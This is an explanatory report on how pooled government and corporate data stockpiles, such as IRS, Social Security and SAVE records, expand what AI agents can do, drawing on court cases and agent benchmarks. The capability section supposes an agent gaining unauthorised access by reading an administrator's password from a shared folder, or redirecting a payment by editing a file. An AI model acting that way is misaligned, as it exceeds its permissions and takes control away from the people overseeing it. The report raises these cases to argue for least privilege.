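# Institutional data stockpiles and the capabilities of future autonomous AI systems

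## What is a data stockpile, and how can an AI agent use one?

A data stockpile is a collection of records that an institution keeps after they have served their original purpose. A hospital records a patient's blood pressure to treat that patient, and a tax office reads a return to calculate one year's tax. The institution then keeps the record because the law requires it or because someone expects to find another use for it. After a few decades, it holds detailed records of millions of people's lives.

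People have always searched data stockpiles, and AI agents can now search them too. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and using software tools. How much it can do with a stockpile depends on the condition of the records and what the institution allows.

### One tax return, from envelope to database

Prepared data means records that someone has already cleaned, linked, labelled and made searchable, so a machine can use them immediately. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and its auditors document these steps in unusual detail, so a paper tax return is a good example.

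Suppose a taxpayer mails a Form 1040, the individual income tax return. Software cannot use the information on the paper form until it is in a computer. There are two ways to get it there, and in the older one, clerks type it in. Under the IRS's *3.24.37 General Instructions* (2025), operators transcribe the form in a step called "original entry", and "key verification" operators then check the record. Each document also has a 14-digit locator number.

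On the newer route, contractors scan the pages and extract the figures digitally. Extraction requires a schema, a document that specifies the data elements, structure and rules for each form. A program uses it to find the box that holds wages, for example, and to check that the value there is allowed. *An Assessment of the IRS's Implementation of the Zero Paper Initiative* (2026), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, describes the process. At some sites, contractor employees only compare the scans with the extracted data and correct the differences. The IRS started with three types of form, and between May and December 2025 the contractors scanned only 2.2 million of the 11.9 million paper forms of those types that it received.

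The figures need cleaning however they are entered. Programs check for totals that don't add up, letters in number fields, and missing schedules. A tax examiner then resolves whatever they flag.

The next step is record linkage, which means deciding which records in different collections concern the same person, organisation or object. The tax return carries a Social Security number, which identifies the taxpayer's account on the IRS's master file. The agency also receives reports about the same person from banks and employers. The IRS explains that its Automated Underreporter system matches those reports against individual returns and picks out people whose returns show less income than the third parties reported. A shared number makes linkage fairly easy, but without one, somebody has to compare names, addresses and birth dates and accept the mistakes that result.

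The labelling step is more recent. In a pilot that the IRS's *Enterprise Data Classification & Tagging* (2026) describes, software samples the values in a database column, tests them against rules for, say, a Social Security number, an income figure or a bank account number, and attaches a tag with a confidence score. The IRS wants the tags for protection: they are to drive automated decisions about who may see which data. But a tag that tells an access system which column to guard also tells any program that can read the catalogue where the bank account numbers are. (The pilot itself uses no AI, according to the IRS.)

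Our taxpayer's form ends up as a few rows in the Enterprise Data Platform, a cloud system open to both IRS employees and software applications. TIGTA's *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies* (2026) counted 46 datasets on the platform in December 2025, with more than 360 million individual taxpayer records and more than 160 million business records. A query can find our taxpayer's rows among them in moments. The IRS spent about $178 million on the platform over three fiscal years.

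Preparing raw records for use is expensive, and the expense gives some idea of how much work they need. In the 2025 filing season, paper made up 6 percent of individual returns but 72 percent of the cost of processing them, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Achieving Paperless Processing* (2026). A paper return costs 43 times as much to process as an electronic one. The IRS estimates that a paper Form 1040 costs $9.85 to process, including typing in the data and resolving errors. The agency also estimates that it holds a billion pages of historical documents, of which it had scanned about 6 percent by July 2025. The rest is also a stockpile, but no software agent can read it while it exists only on paper in storage.

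So a stockpile may be prepared or unprepared, and most are probably some of each. The definition also leaves some cases unclear. If the IRS audits our taxpayer two years later, the audit arguably still serves the purpose for which it collected the return, but research on many years of returns does not. The IRS's *Compliance Data Warehouse* (2020) describes a system built for such research. The warehouse copied data from more than thirty internal systems and from outside bodies such as the Social Security Administration, and arranged it for analysts. The retention rule allowed the agency to destroy the data ten years after the processing year or when it no longer needed the data, whichever came later, so in practice it could keep the data for as long as they stayed useful. None of this is improper, and the word "stockpile" is not meant to suggest that it is.

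### What an agent does with records

Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) break an agent into four components in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, a framework for organisations that deploy agents. A large language model does the reasoning. Tools let the agent edit files, query databases or control devices. Instructions set its role and limits, and a memory carries facts from one step to the next.

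If a user asks an AI agent which restaurants in a city have stopped paying payroll tax, the agent might first look up which tables the database holds, then write a query for restaurants. On reading the result, it might notice that half the rows are businesses that closed years ago and write a better query. The agent works out these steps itself, and they are much easier when someone has already labelled the columns and linked each restaurant to its tax account.

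Data can also serve an AI system earlier, when a developer trains a model on the records. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit patterns in the data. The IRS platform is to support models for what TIGTA calls compliance risk analytics, which help to choose the cases worth pursuing, and a model can learn to make such choices from past returns. It learns mostly general patterns, so it may recognise a suspicious return but be unable to give the income on any particular past return. Training is also hard to undo, because deleting the database afterwards does not change the trained model.

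Lookup, by contrast, does not change the weights. The agent gets the exact entry, as current as the database itself, and loses access when somebody cuts the connection, except to whatever it has already copied into its memory or sent elsewhere. For facts about particular people, lookup is usually more powerful because the answer is in a row of a table, and a learned pattern would only approximate it.

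The last way an agent can use a stockpile is to act through live systems, where the records themselves have effects. The clearest example is a payment file, which lists the accounts and amounts a bank will pay. An agent that can edit the file, rather than only read it, can redirect a payment by changing one account number before the bank runs the file. Khoo and colleagues accordingly list "business transactions", such as processing payments within authorised limits, as a separate capability from managing files and data.

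Whether a stockpile allows this depends on how it connects to other systems. In 2020, ordinary IRS users of the Compliance Data Warehouse had read-only access, and the warehouse held copies, so a wrong figure there would have spoiled a study without changing the taxpayer's refund. The IRS describes the newer platform as the main source of integrated taxpayer data for "transactional and analytical needs", and the papers for the tagging pilot list two-way connections with more than forty other systems, including the one for instalment payments by direct debit. These connections don't by themselves let a program in one system change a payment in another, but a change of settings may be enough to allow it.

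### Capability, affordance and permission

The agent with database access is in one sense "more capable" than the one without it, but that description conflates things worth distinguishing. The clearest vocabulary for distinguishing them comes from a report on loss of control by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

Stix and colleagues define a capability as a behaviour the system can perform under ideal conditions, with the best possible prompting and enough resources. An affordance is a resource or opportunity in the system's surroundings that lets it affect the world, such as an internet connection, an email account or a database. A permission is an authorisation to use a given affordance in a given way. An agent may be able to open a social media site and read the posts there but not have permission to publish any. It may also have permission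 to publish but no way to reach the site, so it can't use the permission until it gains access. Stix and colleagues want to limit both affordances and permissions to what the task requires, which security engineers call least privilege, though they expect commercial and strategic pressure to push society into a "state of vulnerability" eventually.

Khoo and colleagues use these words differently. They call something a capability only if the agent can do it with the tools and resources it actually has, so an agent gains a capability when someone connects the database. That definition is sensible for a risk register, but Apollo's usage works better for thinking about stockpiles because it separates what is in the model from what is stored outside it.

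*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2024), from which Stix and colleagues took their definition of affordances, also distinguishes between a system's absolute and contextual capabilities. Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. For example, a chatbot saved on a disk but not loaded has the absolute capability to hold a conversation, but it has no contextual capabilities. New affordances expand a system's contextual capabilities but don't change its absolute capabilities, which training can expand.

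A latent capability is something a system could do if given a missing input, such as data, without any change to the model. It is one of the system's absolute capabilities but not one of its contextual ones.

Suppose an official asks an AI agent for the names and addresses of every household in one town whose income fell by half last year. The agent understands the question and can write a faultless database query, but it has no household records to run the query on, so the best it can offer is a published average for the town. The next day, an administrator gives it read access to linked tax records. Its weights haven't changed, but it now returns the list in seconds. The list would be very useful to both a welfare office and a predatory lender.

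Permissions can change the outcome again. If the administrator connects the database but authorises only totals for whole towns, the agent has the affordance and lacks the permission, and the list stays latent for as long as the database enforces the rule. (A line in the agent's instructions asking it not to look at individuals is a much weaker thing than a database that refuses.)

*A Causal Framework* and Stix and colleagues both count a retrieval database, a store of text or records that a model consults as it answers, as part of the AI system. By that definition, Tuesday's agent is a different system from Monday's. *A Causal Framework* gives a good reason for this definition. In its example, a model that can't mount cyberattacks on its own may become able to when someone pastes the documentation for attack software into its prompt, so a safety test of the model alone would have missed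 the danger. The argument about stockpiles holds wherever the system's boundary is drawn, as long as it is clear that the model stays fixed and the data changes.

The same paper also defines reachable capabilities, which also include whatever the system could do with affordances it could get for itself. If nobody grants access on Tuesday, but the agent can open a shared folder that contains an administrator's password, the list is reachable. So one has to ask both what an institution has given an agent and what else the agent could get using its current access.

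### Why computing power and tools are different

Besides data, a system may lack computing power or a good tool, and supplying either can also unlock latent capabilities. More computing power would let it reason for longer or run many copies of itself at once. *A Causal Framework* uses the example of GPT-4, a 2023 model that might fail to add two six-digit numbers but could get the right answer by finding a calculator on the web.

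An agent can often make the tools and methods it needs, but not the data in a stockpile. It can write a calculator if it lacks one, and given enough time it can often work out a method nobody taught it, because the answer to a problem in mathematics or programming follows from things it already has. But it has nothing from which to work out the interest that a particular bank paid our taxpayer last year. Similarly, a nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so an agent that thinks about someone's Social Security number for a year will still be guessing, when a single lookup would give it the answer.

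This applies only to facts about particular people and institutions, and even then often but not always. An agent can estimate a salary from a job title and a postcode, sometimes quite well. If it has the tools, it can also gather some facts itself by searching the web or phoning someone. But that takes time and may attract notice, and much of the past can no longer be measured, such as a patient's blood pressure in 2009.

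A strong agent with plenty of computing power could do much of the cleaning, linking and labelling itself if the records are already digital. If so, prepared data should lose some of its advantage over raw data as agents improve, though having the records at all should remain just as much of an advantage. An institution's messy files may therefore become less of a safeguard.

Three questions remain. How much does a stockpile add to what an agent could do with public information and its own reasoning? Can an institution that wants an agent's help limit what the agent can access, and will those limits hold? If they might not hold against stronger systems, should the institution limit the collection itself before those systems exist?

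## What have governments and companies already pooled?

The IRS platform holds one agency's records, and for fifty years US law made it difficult to combine them with another agency's. Since January 2025 the federal government has been trying to connect such collections, and opponents have sued over most of the large steps. Some connections are running, and courts have blocked others. In June 2026 a federal court ruled against one system, which checks whether voters are citizens, but the Supreme Court granted it a reprieve in September.

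### The orders and the reasons for them

On January 20, 2025, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team then led by Elon Musk, and told agency heads to give it "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records". A second order, "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos", followed on March 20. A silo here is a database that only one office can use. Trump told agencies to share and consolidate unclassified records with one another and to drop internal guidance that stood in the way. He also told them to get "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, even where a contractor holds the data. Both orders apply only as far as the law allows, and most of the court cases are about where that limit lies.

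The stated reasons are efficiency and fraud. According to the March order, separate databases make offices duplicate each other's work and make overpayments harder to detect. This is reasonable, since a benefits office may go on paying someone whose death another office recorded months ago, and comparing the two lists is the simplest way to find out. For later programmes, the government also cited immigration enforcement and eligibility checks, chiefly of whether registered voters are citizens.

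*Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) criticizes federal data pooling and describes three waves of it: DOGE's access to agency databases, then the sharing of records with immigration authorities, then the attempt to purge state voter rolls. Schwartz and Trujillo work for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that represents plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits. They argue that combining data people provided to pay taxes, receive benefits or vote leads to mistakes and abuse, and discourages people, especially immigrants and protesters, from taking part in public life.

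### What the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts

Both sides argue about the Privacy Act. Congress passed it after the McCarthy and Watergate eras, when officials had drawn up enemies lists and spied on activists, and when computers had begun to make both easier.

A federal agency generally may not disclose a person's record without that person's consent. Of the dozen or so exceptions, two matter most here. An agency may show a record to its own officers and employees who "have a need for the record in the performance of their duties". It may also disclose a record for a "routine use", which the agency must announce in advance and which must be compatible with the purpose for which it collected the record. The compatibility requirement is a form of purpose limitation, the rule that nobody may use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was gathered for. Agencies must also notify the public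 and take comments when they change a record system in certain ways.

The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and it covers only records that an agency looks up by a name, number or other identifier. Other statutes can override it or add to it, as the separate confidentiality laws for tax returns and Social Security records do. Congress wrote the "need" exception with human employees in mind, and it is not obvious how the exception applies to an AI agent that reads a million records on one employee's behalf.

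### Social Security and personnel files

The Social Security Administration pays benefits to nearly 72 million people and keeps records on almost everyone in the country, including bank account numbers, tax information and medical histories. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent in the Supreme Court case *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees* (2025) describes how the agency used to limit access to these records, even during fraud investigations. Under this form of least privilege, reviewers started with anonymised data and could see names and details only for groups of entries that looked suspicious.

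DOGE asked for identifiable records across the agency's systems. Career officials resigned over it, and a new acting head granted the access. Two unions and an advocacy group sued, and in April 2025 a Maryland judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds while a case proceeds. The judge still let DOGE staff see anonymised data, as well as particular identifiable records if they explained in writing why they needed them.

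On June 6, 2025, the Supreme Court suspended that injunction. The majority listed the usual factors for such a decision, including whether the government was likely to win and who would be harmed in the meantime, and concluded without explanation that they favoured DOGE. Jackson objected that the government had never shown why the anonymised data would not be enough.

The appeals court lifted the injunction on April 10, 2026. A majority found that the plaintiffs had not shown that irreparable harm was likely without it, according to GovExec's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026). But nine judges in the Fourth Circuit's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration* (2026) also held that the plaintiffs had a right to sue, even if DOGE never misused or leaked anything. The government had argued that it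 makes no difference which government employee reads a record. The judges disagreed, saying that it matters a great deal "both in life and in law", and gave the example of a psychiatrist who hands a patient's private journal to the office janitor.

DOGE may have the access, but no appeals court has finally decided whether it is lawful. In January 2026 the government conceded in a court filing that DOGE associates may have improperly accessed sensitive data at the agency, GovExec reported. The Maryland judge has since opened an inquiry into whether DOGE ignored orders to stop, and refused a request to call off the inquiry, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

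The government won a second case in the same appeals court, which unions and veterans had brought over DOGE's access to personal data. That ruling became final in spring 2026, after the court declined to rehear the case (Mealey's, *Mandate Issued In Unions' DOGE Data Access Case After Rehearing Denied*, 2026). But the full court had already rejected parts of the ruling's reasoning when it ruled in the Social Security case.

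A New York court, by contrast, ruled on October 20, 2026 that the Office of Personnel Management broke the Privacy Act when it gave DOGE broad access to its files. The office is the federal government's human resources department, and the files cover tens of millions of current, former and prospective employees. The government had said that DOGE needed the records to modernise computer systems. The judge answered that such work "does not necessarily require access to confidential" personal information, as quoted in Democracy Defenders Fund's *Big Win for Federal Workers* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

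This was a ruling on the merits, while the Social Security decisions were about what should happen while a case was pending, so they don't strictly conflict. The New York judge had also blocked the access in June 2025, but that kind of block doesn't remove copies already made. The plaintiffs now want DOGE staff to delete any copies they still hold, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026).

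### Tax records and immigration enforcement

In 2025 the IRS agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, the last known addresses of people ICE suspected of living in the country unlawfully. ICE asked for the addresses of as many as 1.28 million people.

Section 6103 of the tax code keeps tax information confidential but lets the IRS release some kinds to investigators who submit a proper request. In February 2026, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in one challenge to the IRS's information-sharing agreement with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement*, the panel reasoned that the IRS may, on receiving a complete request, disclose information that did not come from the taxpayer,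 and that the statute treats a taxpayer's address as such information for this purpose.

A valid request has to include the taxpayer's address, partly so that the IRS can confirm it has the right person. But the IRS let its system accept any request with a five-digit or nine-digit number in the address field, even if the number wasn't a real ZIP code. The IRS had sent 47,289 records to ICE by the time a judge stopped the programme (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The appeals court upheld the block on September 8, 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

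The rule for matching ICE's requests to IRS records was so loose that a request could pass with no address at all. A human clerk would probably have queried an address of "00000". The IRS had already admitted to sharing thousands of immigrants' information by mistake, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal*. In the September ruling, which FedScoop quotes, the court warned that staff who wilfully disclose tax information face "steep civil and criminal consequences".

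The two appeals rulings are compatible. ICE can have addresses if it makes proper requests, but the IRS must still do the checks even though there are a million requests. However, the second ruling came more than a year after the IRS began processing the requests, and a court can't undo ICE officers' knowledge of addresses they have already seen.

### Citizenship checks and voter rolls

SAVE, short for Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements, is the most machine-ready of the new connections. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, runs it. Congress set it up in 1986 to check the immigration status of people applying for benefits, and for nearly four decades it mainly searched DHS's own immigration files. An official usually entered an identifier such as an alien registration number and got back one person's status. The system couldn't search by Social Security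 number or check a list of people at once, and it could rarely confirm the citizenship of anyone born in the United States.

In 2025 DHS connected it to Social Security's records. The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) sets out how a query now works:

1. A state uploads names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers, for one voter or for many at once.
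2. DHS sends them to Social Security, which compares them with its own records.
3. Social Security returns a true-or-false match for each name, number and date of birth. It adds whether the person is a citizen, is dead or was born abroad.
4. DHS posts the results, and the state can download them as a single file.

The process takes seconds to days, depending on whether a person has to step in. It can also add to DHS's stockpile. If the state supplied only part of a Social Security number and the Social Security Administration still finds the person, it gives DHS the full nine digits to keep.

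The records are well linked but sometimes wrong. One person in the lawsuit is a registered voter in Louisiana whose Social Security record does not show that she has become a citizen. The state would probably have asked her for proof. Any program that reads the citizenship column, including an AI agent, would repeat the mistake unless it had reason to doubt the column.

On June 22, 2026, a federal judge in Washington ruled that the expanded system violated the Social Security Act, the Privacy Act and the law on how agencies make rules. The judge wrote that the government had "knowingly trampled on the privacy rights of American citizens", as quoted in *Federal Judge Shuts Down Trump-Vance Voter Purge Database* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), one of the plaintiffs.

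The government asked the courts to suspend the ruling during its appeal. On September 4 the D.C. Circuit refused by two votes to one, largely because the government had raised its main argument only after it lost. Three weeks later the Supreme Court granted the request, by six votes to three according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026).

The majority's argument in the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) rests on a 1996 immigration law that forbids any official to restrict the sending of citizenship information to DHS, "notwithstanding any other provision" of law. The majority read this as allowing DHS to request and receive the information regardless of the Privacy Act, since officials would otherwise have to break one law to obey the other. Jackson argued in dissent that the 1996 law stops officials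 from creating their own restrictions, and that Congress itself imposed this one. The majority called the distinction between restrictions from officials and from Congress illusory.

SAVE may therefore run while the appeal continues. Though provisional, the ruling shows how easily another statute can displace the Privacy Act. But the 1996 law concerns citizenship and immigration status, so the same argument would not obviously help an agency that wanted medical histories or bank details.

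States choose which voters to check through SAVE, but the Justice Department wanted to run the checks itself. It told states to hand over their unredacted voter rolls so that it could compare them with immigration databases. Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned* reports that another judge in Washington struck down this policy in October 2026, because the voting laws that the department relied on exist to protect the right to vote, not to take it away. The demands had "mostly failed" by then, according to News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026). Mock's *DOJ asks court to let it continue its voter roll purging program* (2026) reports that the department asked the court to let the programme continue anyway.

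In some places, the administration had enough data to act on. It said it had found more than 20,000 registered voters in California who might not be citizens, and it wanted their ballots set aside. State officials disputed the data. Hours before the November midterms, Judge Tanya Chutkan ordered the government to stop sending such lists to election officials, though individual SAVE checks could continue (Matthews, 2026, *Trump's DOJ Blocked From Sending 'Noncitizen' Voter Lists*). She found that the lists probably broke federal privacy and rulemaking laws (Knutson, 2026, *In victory for voters, judge orders Trump administration to stop challenging votes*). The administration said it was enforcing election law and keeping noncitizens from voting. Noncitizen voting is already illegal, and it is rare.

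The most ambitious plan comes from an order of March 31, 2026, which would have DHS and Social Security compile a "State Citizenship List" for every state, naming the confirmed citizens who live there and may vote, and have the Postal Service deliver mail ballots only to people on the list. Unlike SAVE, which checks people whom a state has named, these lists would form a standing record of nearly every adult citizen. In July an appeals court in Boston kept the order on hold for the midterms, but only in the 23 states that had sued (Bynum, 2026, *US appeals court upholds injunction that blocks Trump's order*). EPIC (2026) filed a separate suit on September 1, arguing that no statute authorises the lists and that DHS itself has admitted they will contain widespread errors.

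### Britain, Europe and China

Other governments are also pooling records, and some of them have put more thought into who may ask what.

The European Health Data Space is a set of rules the EU adopted in 2025, not a database. Hospitals, insurers and registries keep their own records and publish descriptions of what they have. Anyone who wants to use the records for research or policy, including a company, applies to a national "health data access body" and states the purpose. Permitted purposes include training and testing AI systems, but not advertising or deciding what to charge someone for insurance. If the body grants a permit, it links the relevant records, removes or replaces the names, and puts the result in a secure computing environment. The user can work there but may take away only results that identify nobody. Patients can opt out. Most of the rules on research use do not apply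 until March 2029.

An AI agent in one of those environments could read a great deal of data but export very little of it. It would also work with data prepared for one stated purpose, which is roughly the opposite of "full and prompt access".

Britain's Labour Party promised a National Data Library in its 2024 manifesto, to bring together existing research programmes and support public services. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government published in January 2025, recommended picking at least five valuable public datasets to open to AI researchers. Neither document specified which records the library would link or who could query them.

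China treats public data partly as an economic resource. Under 2024 guidelines, government bodies are to share data with one another, publish some of it, and license some to approved operators, which turn it into products for sale. A 2022 policy requires that raw data stay where they are and be "usable but not visible". For example, a bank might ask an operator whether a loan applicant's stated income matches official records and get a yes or no without seeing the records. This limits what the bank learns but does little to limit what the state learns, since the 2024 guidelines also call for more sharing among agencies.

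### What companies can reach, and what brokers sell

Companies have silos too. MIT Technology Review Insights, the magazine's custom publishing arm, asked 300 executives how much of their companies' data is accessible to AI systems. The average was 45 percent, with lower averages in health care (40 percent) and finance (33 percent).

These figures are rough. They come from executives, few of whom could have measured all the data their company holds, and the survey's sponsor, Google Cloud, sells products that would increase the share AI can reach. "Reach" can also mean very different things. One bank whose AI can read a third of its data might have connected every customer account but left out old emails, while another might have done the reverse. Still, it's plausible that finance and health care are below average. They hold some of the most sensitive records about people, and strict rules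 or the old computer systems they often use could keep AI out.

A government agency that can't get data from another agency can often buy something similar from a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people, usually without dealing with them directly. Brokers take this information from public registers, phone apps, advertising networks and other companies' customer files. They clean it and link it into profiles before selling it.

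US agencies regularly buy this data. In a report released in 2023, a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence found that intelligence agencies buy a large amount of it, that it is useful to them, and that it raises serious privacy problems. The panel recommended that the agencies catalogue what they buy, which suggests that they had no full list. The same year, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that ICE, Customs and Border Protection, and the Secret Service had bought phone location data without following their own privacy policies.

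Since a 2018 Supreme Court decision, police have generally needed a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. Some agencies believe this requirement does not apply to records they can buy on the open market. The Privacy Act adds little protection, because it governs the agencies' own systems and mostly does not cover data brokers' databases. An agency can search a broker's database for years without merging it with other data.

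### Merged, linkable and separate

"Pooled" can therefore mean different things. EPIC calls the expanded SAVE system a "massive government database", but the courts describe it as two agencies' databases with a connection between them. An AI agent would encounter three situations.

Some records are physically merged, so one institution holds them and a single query can search them. The IRS platform is the largest example here. Smaller examples are the 47,289 addresses transferred to ICE, the Social Security numbers that DHS keeps after a SAVE query, and any copies DOGE staff may have. The State Citizenship Lists would be another example if the government completes them.

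Other records are only linkable. They are stored separately but share a key, such as a Social Security number, and someone has built a way to query across them. SAVE works this way, and the European system is meant to. Brokers' files can be linked to government files by name, address or phone number.

The rest of the data has not been pooled. In the cases described here, ICE received people's addresses but not their incomes, and SAVE shares citizenship information but not medical history. Most states have not given the Justice Department their full voter rolls. More than half of the average company's data is inaccessible to its AI systems, if the survey is roughly accurate.

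Merged records are much more convenient for a human analyst than linkable ones. The difference would matter less for an AI agent, because it can query two databases and join the results itself. Linkable records stay separate mostly for lack of permission to join them, and permission can change in a day, as it did for SAVE when the Supreme Court ruled.

Records kept separately are safer because someone must first connect or copy them, though that may not take long. Trump ordered the new citizenship checks in March 2025, and DHS launched the expanded SAVE two months later. The League of Women Voters and other plaintiffs sued that September and waited nine months for a judgment.

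## How does prepared data raise what an agent can do on its first day?

Suppose a state tax office gives an agent access to its business records and asks which restaurants deduct payroll tax from their staff's wages and then keep the money. A new human investigator might need weeks before they could start looking for these restaurants. They would first have to find the right tables, repair and join them, and learn what a normal restaurant looks like and what the office's odd codes mean. An office with prepared data has done most of that work before the agent starts.

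*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that prepared data matters more and more because agents increasingly fail for lack of the right information, even when they can reason well enough. The evidence for this is stronger for some parts of an agent's job than for others.

### What preparation does for each part of a task

The agent has to find the right records first, and in a large organisation this can take longer than anything else. OpenAI's internal data platform holds 70,000 datasets, many of them nearly alike. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026), in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent*, show the company's agent working out how many logged-in people used ChatGPT's image generator each day. Without notes from earlier work, it was still going after 22 minutes and 41 seconds. With notes that pointed to the right tables, it took 1 minute and 22 seconds. (This is one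 example, which the company picked.)

*LakeQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same step on a much larger scale. It gave agents 40 million files from Wikipedia and the US government's open data site, and questions that each needed about 13 documents. On a subset of 135 questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 111 wrong, and in 91 of those cases it never read any file it needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, with 90 wrong, and in 41 of those it never read a needed file. So search was the main obstacle for GPT-5.2 and a bit less than half the problem for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though both models are now old.

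A catalogue also helps less when there is less data to search. *An Agentic Approach to Metadata Reasoning* (2026) reports an average score of 95.8 percent for an agent choosing tables from small, tidy databases. The score combines precision, the share of chosen tables that are right, with recall, the share of the right tables that are chosen. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave their agent the right files from a collection of under 2,000, and its score rose only from 72 to 75 out of 100.

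Cleaning removes faults that the agent would otherwise have to notice. In *RADAR*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted faults in up to a tenth of the rows of clean tables. These included blank cells, a resting heart rate of 220, and end times earlier than start times. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could run code, answered every question correctly on the clean tables, but its performance fell by 59 percent on the faulty ones. Newer models presumably notice more faults, but noticing them still takes work. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about fraud reports whose answer lies in 52 files, one for each state or territory, with irregular headers. An agent that opens and cleans them one by one uses up its 30 allowed steps before it can answer.

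If tables are already linked, the agent doesn't have to match records across them itself. This matching, called record linkage, is hard when the tables share no identifying number. Yang and colleagues had agents build tools for it. Agents that saw full worked solutions to practice questions built a tool that matched metropolitan areas by state and name, even where the punctuation differed, while agents that saw only the questions built one that only cleaned up state names.

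The agent also needs base rates, meaning how common something is in the whole population. Nobody can tell from one restaurant's return whether spending a fifth of its takings on wages is ordinary or suspicious, but an agent with every restaurant's return can see at once how unusual the figure is. *Data Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence from a test of filling in missing values in tables. A model built specially for tables had an average error of 0.163, against 0.235 to 0.296 for general language models, which rely more on what they know about the world. But older statistical methods, which also work from the patterns in the table, did worse than the language models, so having base rates in the data only helps a system that can extract them.

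Old cases let an agent check its guesses. For example, an agent might have a rule that picks out 500 suspicious restaurants. If the stockpile includes last year's audits, the agent can apply the rule to last year's returns and count how many of the restaurants it flags really owed money. This makes the final answer more reliable, but the gain was small in the only measurement here. When Yang and colleagues gave their tool-building agents the correct answers to the practice questions, accuracy on the final test rose by just 0.2 points, because the agents could already learn nearly as much by rerunning the questions and comparing the evidence. Full solutions added 3 points. Audits may help more than this suggests, because an agent can't learn whether a restaurant owner lied by rereading the tax return.

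Finally, an agent needs to know how the institution works, and this knowledge has the largest measured effect. Anthropic (2026) uses its own Claude model to answer staff questions about the business. Without written guidance on which tables to use, which filters to apply and which mistakes to avoid, Claude never got more than 21 percent of the test questions right. With the guidance, it got over 95 percent. Ang and colleagues show how such knowledge can matter by describing a database with a table called ActivityHistory. An agent counting sales activities would naturally use that table, but it is a log of changes, and the activities are in two other tables with plainer names.

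Anthropic also tried giving Claude direct access to thousands of old queries and analyses. Accuracy changed by less than a point, although for about 80 percent of the questions Claude got wrong, the answer was in those files and Claude had read them. So somebody has to distill a large archive of past work before it gives an agent knowledge of the institution. But when Anthropic had a language model write definitions of its business measures from raw tables and old queries, the definitions did more harm than good.

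### A worked example in hours

A hypothetical task takes people 1,000 hours: 400 to find the data, 300 to clean it, 200 to link it and 100 to analyse it. The table shows how the savings from prepared data combine with the agent's own speed, giving the total hours under different assumptions.

| Who does the work | Raw records | Prepared records |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI does the analysis 50 times faster | 902 | 2 |
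| AI also finds, cleans and links 20 times faster | 47 | 2 |

A very fast AI analyst saves little time on raw records, because 900 of the job's 1,000 hours go to preparing the data. AI alone makes the job 1.1 times faster, and prepared data alone makes it 10 times faster. Together they make it 500 times faster, compared with 11 times if the gains simply multiplied. AI and prepared data are what economists call complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is present.

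The example exaggerates how much of the work is preparation by putting it at 90 percent. Dodds (2020), in *Do data scientists spend 80% of their time cleaning data*, tried to trace the popular 80 percent claim and found only one survey close to it, which reached 79 percent by including data collection. Another survey put gathering and cleaning together at 26 percent. Anaconda's *2022 State of Data Science* (2022), a survey of about 3,500 people, put preparation and cleaning at 38 percent. At 38 percent, AI alone would cut the 1,000 hours to 392, prepared data alone would cut them to 620, and both together would cut them to about 12. The combined gain would still be 81-fold, far more than the fourfold gain from multiplying the two separate gains.

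The bottom row of the table is a bigger problem for the argument, because an AI that can analyse data can probably also find, clean and link it. If it does those things 20 times faster than people, the 900 hours become 45, and the whole job takes 47 hours without any help from the institution. Preparing the data in advance then saves 45 hours instead of 900. An agent can also keep what it has built, so it needs to spend those 45 hours only once for many similar tasks.

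In Yang and colleagues' tests, prepared data helped an agent most when it had few steps to work with. Their agents built catalogues, indexes and cleaning tools for two collections of files, and another agent, running on Claude Sonnet 5, then answered new questions with and without them. With a limit of 10 steps per question, the tools raised its accuracy by 22.6 points on one collection and 30.4 on the other. The gains fell to 9.3 and 21.7 points at 15 steps, and to about 3 and 9 at 30 steps. An agent with more time can do more of the preparation itself, so it matters less whether someone did it beforehand. Other agents had made the tools without any human marking their work, so the institution had not needed to prepare anything.

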